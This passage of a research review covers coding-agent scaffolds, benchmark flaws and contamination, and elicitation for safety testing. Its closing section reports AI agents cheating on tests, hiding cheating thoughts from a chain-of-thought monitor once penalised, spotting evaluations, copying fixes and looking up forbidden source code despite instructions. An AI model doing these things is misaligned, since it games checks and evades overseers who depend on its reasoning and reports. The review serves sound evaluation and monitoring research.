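The edit command mattered most. Without it, the rest of the interface did no better than the plain shell, where a model has to rewrite a whole file or use terse substitution commands that give no feedback. The search experiment supports the "new kind of user" claim most directly. Showing matches one by one, as editors designed for people do, was worse than having no search commands at all, because the model kept moving to the next match until it had seen every one, which could use up its budget. The smaller differences are less certain, because three points are only nine tasks and Yang and colleagues found that the tasks SWE-agent solved varied considerably from run to run.

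Editing remained difficult even with the special command. In 51.7% of runs on the full test, the syntax check rejected at least one edit. An edit attempt had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the failed Lite runs by cause, and its labels agreed with their own labels for 87% of a sample. Repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of failures. In another 52.0%, the model wrote a fix that was wrong or too narrow, which a better editor would probably not have prevented.

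### A hundred lines and a shell

In July 2025, the group released mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of Python. According to the SWE-bench team, it resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers had screened. It later scored above 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its only tool is the shell, and it runs each command independently. It has no file viewer or special edit command, and it keeps the whole history, although each of these choices had lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score in 2024. The SWE-agent team writes that more capable models have made much of its earlier work on tools and interfaces unnecessary, and it now recommends mini-SWE-agent as the default.

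The 65% isn't directly comparable to SWE-agent's 18%, because both the tasks and the models differ. But mini-SWE-agent's scores have since risen sharply while its interface has stayed almost the same. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026, it resolved 54.4% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97.0% with Claude Opus 5. Some of that rise may come from models having seen the solutions in training.

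The SWE-bench team now uses mini-SWE-agent for its default comparison of models on Verified. Willison points out that using the same prompt for every model makes the comparison fair, but that the comparison doesn't measure the quality of different scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Researchers have to run the same model in several scaffolds to find out whether scaffolds still matter.

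### Does the scaffold still matter?

Vals AI, which tests models, ran two models in mini-SWE-agent and in their developers' own coding tools. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on a cleaned-up version of a later test. Two of the scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing.

| Model | Test | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Other scaffolds (%) |
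|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | 88.6 | Claude Code 85.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 82.6 | Codex 76.4, Factory 76.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6 | Pi 96.6, OpenCode 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 97.5 | Pi 96.0, OpenCode 97.7 |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 89.9 | Pi 84.1, OpenCode 91.6 |

The plain shell was never more than 1.7 points behind the best alternative. Two models' scores were so high that a scaffold could hardly have raised them. Inkling, the weakest of the three open-weight models, had the largest spread, 7.5 points. That is consistent with weaker models depending more on their scaffold, but it doesn't show that Inkling needed a richer interface, because its low score came from Pi, which has the extra tools.

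Scaffolds now seem to affect cost more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in Pi, though GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds. In Vals AI's tests, mini-SWE-agent cost more than twice as much per task as Claude Code or Codex, so its lead may partly come from spending more. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that tokens per solved task varied by up to 40 times, while success rates for the same model differed by no more than eight points.

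METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar result on tasks that were not close to solved. *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared how long a task models could complete in different scaffolds, based on the time people need for it. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of statistical resamples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold Triframe in only 14.5% of resamples. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions and rates them before each step, much like a one-level Tree of Thoughts. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR notes that its versions of Claude Code and Codex were still rough, and that both products are mostly used with a person checking in, while its tests run without one.

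Other evidence suggests that scaffolds can matter a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that results for the same model differ by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds, and that the best scaffold depends on the model. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%, although that range combines two versions of the model and covers fewer scaffolds.

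*ReCreate* (2026) compares five agents that all use GPT-4o. The best solved 147 Lite tasks, and the five solved 184 different tasks between them. The paper cites this gap as evidence that better scaffolds could recover the other 37. Some of the gap is probably due to chance, since a single scaffold also solves different tasks from run to run.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tried to divide the credit statistically, using 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. The analysis assumes that the probability P of solving a task follows

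ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = μ + γ + δ − b

where μ is the model's ability, γ is the scaffold's contribution, δ is anything particular to that pairing, and b is the difficulty of the task. The variation in each of the first three terms then gives its share of the differences in ability between agents.

Because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, the data often can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Among the 35 runs with enough overlap to separate them, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. With so few runs, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks with much more overlap, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%. The pairing can still matter in individual cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only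 26% in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

These shares also depend on which systems are in the data. The SWE-bench runs date from 2023 to 2026, and models improved so much in that time that they would account for most of the variation even if scaffolds made a real difference to each model. Bulut's predictions are more useful for choosing a scaffold. For combinations of model and scaffold that were not in the data used to make them, the predictions missed the resolve rate by 7.4 points on average. Averaging the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing the scaffold added almost nothing.

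The comparisons suggest that SWE-agent's interface made up for weaknesses in the models of 2024, which struggled with multi-line edits in a shell and were easily distracted by long output. Once models could handle both, the interface helped less. This narrows the claim that models need their own interfaces but doesn't refute it, because interface design can still halve the cost of a task. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, also consider agent-computer interfaces transitional, but for a different reason. They expect developers to build software for agents from the start, so that no one has to adapt programs made for people. Their argument is conceptual, without experiments.

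### From scaffolds to training data

The group's work included training from the start. With SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues released about 19,000 issues and fixes from 37 other projects, and used them to train a model called SWE-Llama. It learned to write a patch in one attempt from retrieved files, and resolved only 0.7% of the benchmark's issues. The training examples weren't required to include tests, so there was often no way to check a new attempt at the same problem.

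SWE-smith, which the team released in May 2025, produces tasks that software can check. Each SWE-bench task starts from a past fix and requires reconstructing a working copy of the project for it. SWE-smith instead sets up a working copy once and then breaks it, for example by having a language model rewrite a function to include a bug. If tests that used to pass now fail, the broken code becomes a task, and a repair succeeds when the tests pass again. The team made about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects this way. They ran a stronger model on some of the tasks in SWE-agent and trained an open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, on its successful runs. The trained model resolved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

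A model trained on recorded runs from one scaffold can do poorly in another. *DCAS* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next found this with models trained on runs from OpenHands, another coding scaffold, and then used in SWE-agent. Models trained on SWE-agent runs did moderately well in OpenHands. The SWE-agent team recommends mini-SWE-agent for training partly to avoid this problem.

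The skill may also transfer poorly to other kinds of programming task. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tests the SWE-smith models on a coding task set in a copy of the web framework Django. In the SWE-agent scaffold, they beat their base models. But SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 39.6 with ten steps in the scaffold and 66.6 without the scaffold. Without it, the model did no better than its base model. Ten steps were too few, since it reached 63.5 in the scaffold with 75. The 7-billion-parameter version did much better with the scaffold, scoring 24.5 against 5.9 without it.

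## What these methods mean for measuring agents' abilities and risks

A test score measures a model and its scaffold together. This matters for safety because developers use test results to decide which precautions a model needs before release. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance. If testers do this badly, they underestimate the model's abilities, and someone else may later get better results from it without retraining it.

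### Ability that a test can miss

Recent models do about equally well in most good coding scaffolds, but a poor one can still hide much of what they can do. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard that another Princeton team runs on 50 of the Verified tasks, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 72% in SWE-agent and 40% in a general-purpose scaffold. OpenAI's o3 scored 46% in SWE-agent and zero in the general-purpose scaffold, although the second run cost more ($586, against $483). The zero probably reflects a fault in the setup, since o3 fixed nearly half of the same bugs in SWE-agent.

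To compare such gains across different tests, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* converts them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computing power C, and some enhancement, such as a better prompt or scaffold, raises its score to p*. If a model without the enhancement would need training compute C′ to reach p*, then

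compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

On school arithmetic, for example, chain of thought improved the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute. The gain from chain of thought was therefore equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute.

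The paper gives no compute-equivalent gain for Tree of Thoughts because the calculation requires scores for larger models without the tree, and Yao and colleagues had mostly used GPT-4, the strongest model available to them. The paper estimates only the compute needed to run the method. The search makes about 280 model calls per game, but most are shorter than a full solution, so the estimate is more than 100 times the compute of a single chain of thought.

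LATS, a 2023 agent, adds a tree search to a loop of actions and observations. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a few-shot prompt. GPT-4 took an estimated ten times as much compute to train, so LATS improved GPT-3.5's performance by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would have, at about 80 times the running cost.

The paper estimates that switching from ReAct to LATS improves HotpotQA scores as much as increasing compute about 400-fold. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the test, so the paper assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct, which gives 10^(39/15) ≈ 400. The paper calls this estimate very uncertain because it extrapolates a long way from two models.

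Even with better data, the unit could overstate how much an enhancement improves a model. More training compute usually helps with many kinds of task, while an enhancement may help with only a few, so a gain of 10 on one test doesn't mean the model is as capable overall as one trained with ten times the compute. A very large gain may also just mean that extra training hardly improves scores on that test.

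Even so, most of the enhancements in the paper had gains above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Many people can afford that, so someone other than the developer may be the first to discover what a model can do. The paper suggests a safety buffer, with protections starting before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. Developers have been vague about how large the buffer should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% on this point because its policy acknowledged the uncertainty about later enhancements but didn't specify how large a buffer it left for them.

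Newer work mostly measures elicitation by its effect on test scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench Verified, which were 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. It also cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper lagged the frontier of its time by 10.85 points on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. Measured safety may depend less on the scaffold than measured ability does. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* also cites a study of six leading models in which Gringras found that scaffolds had only small effects on safety benchmarks when the question format stayed the same.

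What counts as good elicitation is also changing. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) finds that search trees, separate planners and teams of workers help strong models little on machine-learning engineering tasks, and often make them worse. It suggests this is because developers now train models inside a coding agent's loop, where they learn to plan, recover from errors and decide when to stop. The preview versions of DeepSeek V4 did about as well in a plain chat as in a coding agent. The final versions, which had much more of this training on a similar base, did clearly better in the agent. The evidence is only suggestive, but if the explanation is right, testers of strong models should focus less on finding a clever scaffold and more on checking whether the basic loop works and whether further training could add ability.

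### SWE-bench as a gauge of progress

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm, OpenAI monitors progress in autonomous software engineering. In 2024 the company had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. On 23 February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on this set and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models.

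It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests require code details that aren't specified in the task description. In another 26, they check for features that the description doesn't include. The share of flawed tasks among the other 362 is unknown but probably lower, since models usually solve them.

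One flawed task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make diagrams show the data types that programmers have declared. The programmer who fixed the original issue happened to write a new function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. A solution that works but uses another name fails with an import error.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named edit_only, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. To look for more cases of such recall, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some fixes exactly, and Gemini did so from the task's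 ID number alone. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for hints.

This is contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. Later results suggest that the effect could be considerable. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on Vals AI's leaderboard, so it failed only 15 tasks. If Vals AI used the original tests, the model passed at least 67 of the 82 or so flawed tasks, where correct code will often fail. In that case, it must have either remembered the fixes or become very good at guessing what the tests required.

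OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, a data company, had built this similar but harder test, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety also switched to it for its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Elicitation may explain part of this rise, because Anthropic used its own scaffold to measure Claude Fable 5's 80.3%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

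On 8 July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and engineers reviewed separately. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the test). The engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company had found some models copying the fix from the project's history.

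Tests that are too strict make a model look less capable than it is, while weak tests, copied fixes and contamination make it look more capable. These errors don't reliably cancel out, and a single percentage doesn't show which is larger. For decisions about risk, underestimating a model's abilities is usually more dangerous than overestimating them.

### Tests closer to real work

In his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then at OpenAI, argues that AI research used to consist mostly of inventing training methods, and that deciding what to measure now matters more. He says researchers have found a general recipe that combines large-scale language training, reasoning and acting, and reinforcement learning. A method designed for one task might improve results by 5%, he writes, while the next general model improves them by 30% without targeting that task. In his view, the same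 recipe soon solves harder benchmarks too. The history of SWE-Bench Pro fits his prediction well, though flawed tasks make it hard to tell how many of its problems models have really solved.

Yao also argues that AI beats people at exams and games but has changed the economy little. He blames this partly on two assumptions that most tests share. One is that an agent receives a task and then works alone, whereas a real assistant has to keep talking to the person it works for. The other is that tasks are independent. A programmer gets better at fixing a codebase as she comes to know it, but an agent on SWE-bench starts afresh with every issue. Making the questions harder doesn't remove either assumption, so he wants researchers to design tests that do.

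*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) drops the second assumption. It has models write programs that compete against each other in games such as poker and simulated tank battles. In each of 15 rounds, a model working through mini-SWE-agent has up to 30 turns to improve its code before the programs play. Only what the model has written into its own files carries over between rounds, and it has to work out from the game logs what went wrong.

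Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first among eight models, with an Elo rating of 1,385, against 1,366 for GPT-5 and 1,343 for o3. (Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven.) After losing a round, Claude won the next one less than a third of the time, compared with 71% of rounds overall. Yang and colleagues see this as a failure to adapt. That may be part of the explanation, but a model that has just lost is also more likely to be facing a strong opponent, and it plays the same opponent in the next round.

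Claude won no rounds against a program written by a human expert. The gap looked narrower in a later experiment, where models climbed a ladder of human-written programs, moving up each time they beat one. In its best runs, GPT-5 mini reached rung 57 of 58 in one game and rung 260 of 264 in another, while the other three models in the main comparison stopped earlier. In March 2026 CodeClash still listed only the original eight models, so it had no ratings for their much stronger successors.

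*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) keeps tasks independent but makes them far larger. Models get a working program and its manual and must rebuild the program from scratch. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. The models can run the original but can't read its code or use the internet, and they choose the programming language and structure themselves. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, then compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. None of the first nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. By 11 May, ProgramBench (2026) listed GPT-5.5 as having fully rebuilt one program (0.5%) and nearly rebuilt 13.5%.

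The near-zero scores partly reflect the strict standard, since a program fails if it mishandles one odd case among hundreds. Yang and colleagues checked that no test used an option missing from the manual, but a model still has to think to try the right inputs. Safeguards were a separate obstacle to testing Claude Fable 5. They sent some prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and on ProgramBench they did so every time, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Outside testers therefore could not measure how the stronger model would have performed, whatever scaffold they used.

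An agent's success also depends on what information users include in their requests. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 opening requests that programmers had typed to coding agents. Of these, 88% stated the problem and little else, compared with 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. When the researchers rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the users' requests, the resolve rates of seven models fell by 6.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the seven, dropped from 53.9% to 45.9%. Saying what the program should do instead raised success on bug fixes by about eight points, while instructions for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference and casual wording had little effect.

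The drop doesn't directly measure how much worse the results would be for real users. Kim and colleagues shortened the requests but kept the same tests, so some models may have failed because they didn't guess a detail the request didn't mention, the same flaw OpenAI found in its audits. Real users can also reply when an agent misunderstands them, which the experiment didn't allow. The experiment didn't include any of the strongest models.

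### Harmful actions and readable thoughts

In the ethics statement of the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues warn that a model connected to the outside world might look up private information or take harmful actions. They limited their agent to Wikipedia, which it could not edit, and to a simulated shop where it could not spend money. Their impact statement for Tree of Thoughts has a similar warning about future uses that involve people or outside systems. EnIGMA, a 2024 version of SWE-agent for security exercises, showed that interfaces that help a model investigate and repair software also help it find and exploit weaknesses.

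Both papers also present readable reasoning as a safety benefit because people can inspect and correct it. The claim is stronger for Tree of Thoughts, whose software keeps or discards a partial solution according to the model's written rating. Readers can see from the record exactly why the search took a particular branch, though not why the model gave that rating. In ReAct, the next action doesn't have to follow from the preceding thought. Models have since learned to search within one long chain of thought, which doesn't guarantee that their written ratings determine which branch they take.

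Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested how complete such reasoning is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. But these hints were easy to use without working through any steps. When METR repeated the test that year with hints that took several steps to use, the written reasoning nearly always revealed them. Written reasoning therefore seems most informative when a model needs it to do the task, as it would for most complicated plans to cause harm.

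Training can destroy the advantage of reading an agent's thoughts. Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model monitoring a coding agent detected cheating much better when it could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only the agent's actions. When they also penalised the agent for thoughts about cheating, it learned to leave them out and often went on cheating. ReAct's first thoughts came from prompting a model that had not been trained for the task, so they were not subject to this pressure.

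In practice, readable reasoning has still been useful in 2026. OpenAI could tell that GPT-5.2 was drawing on memory because of the model's remark about Django. Snorkel AI (2026), which sells training data and runs its own coding benchmark, found signs in 49% of Claude Fable 5's trials that the model had identified the trial as a test, against 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2% for GPT-5.5. These signs often came with a search for an existing solution. The low figure for GPT-5.5 could mean that it rarely identifies a test or rarely writes this down, and the transcripts aren't enough to tell which.

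Even a full transcript can be hard to judge. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access on ProgramBench and told them not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges found violations by the three stronger models in 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, although each had the record of what the model wrote and did. Outside researchers often have less information, since products such as Codex show them only a summary of the reasoning.
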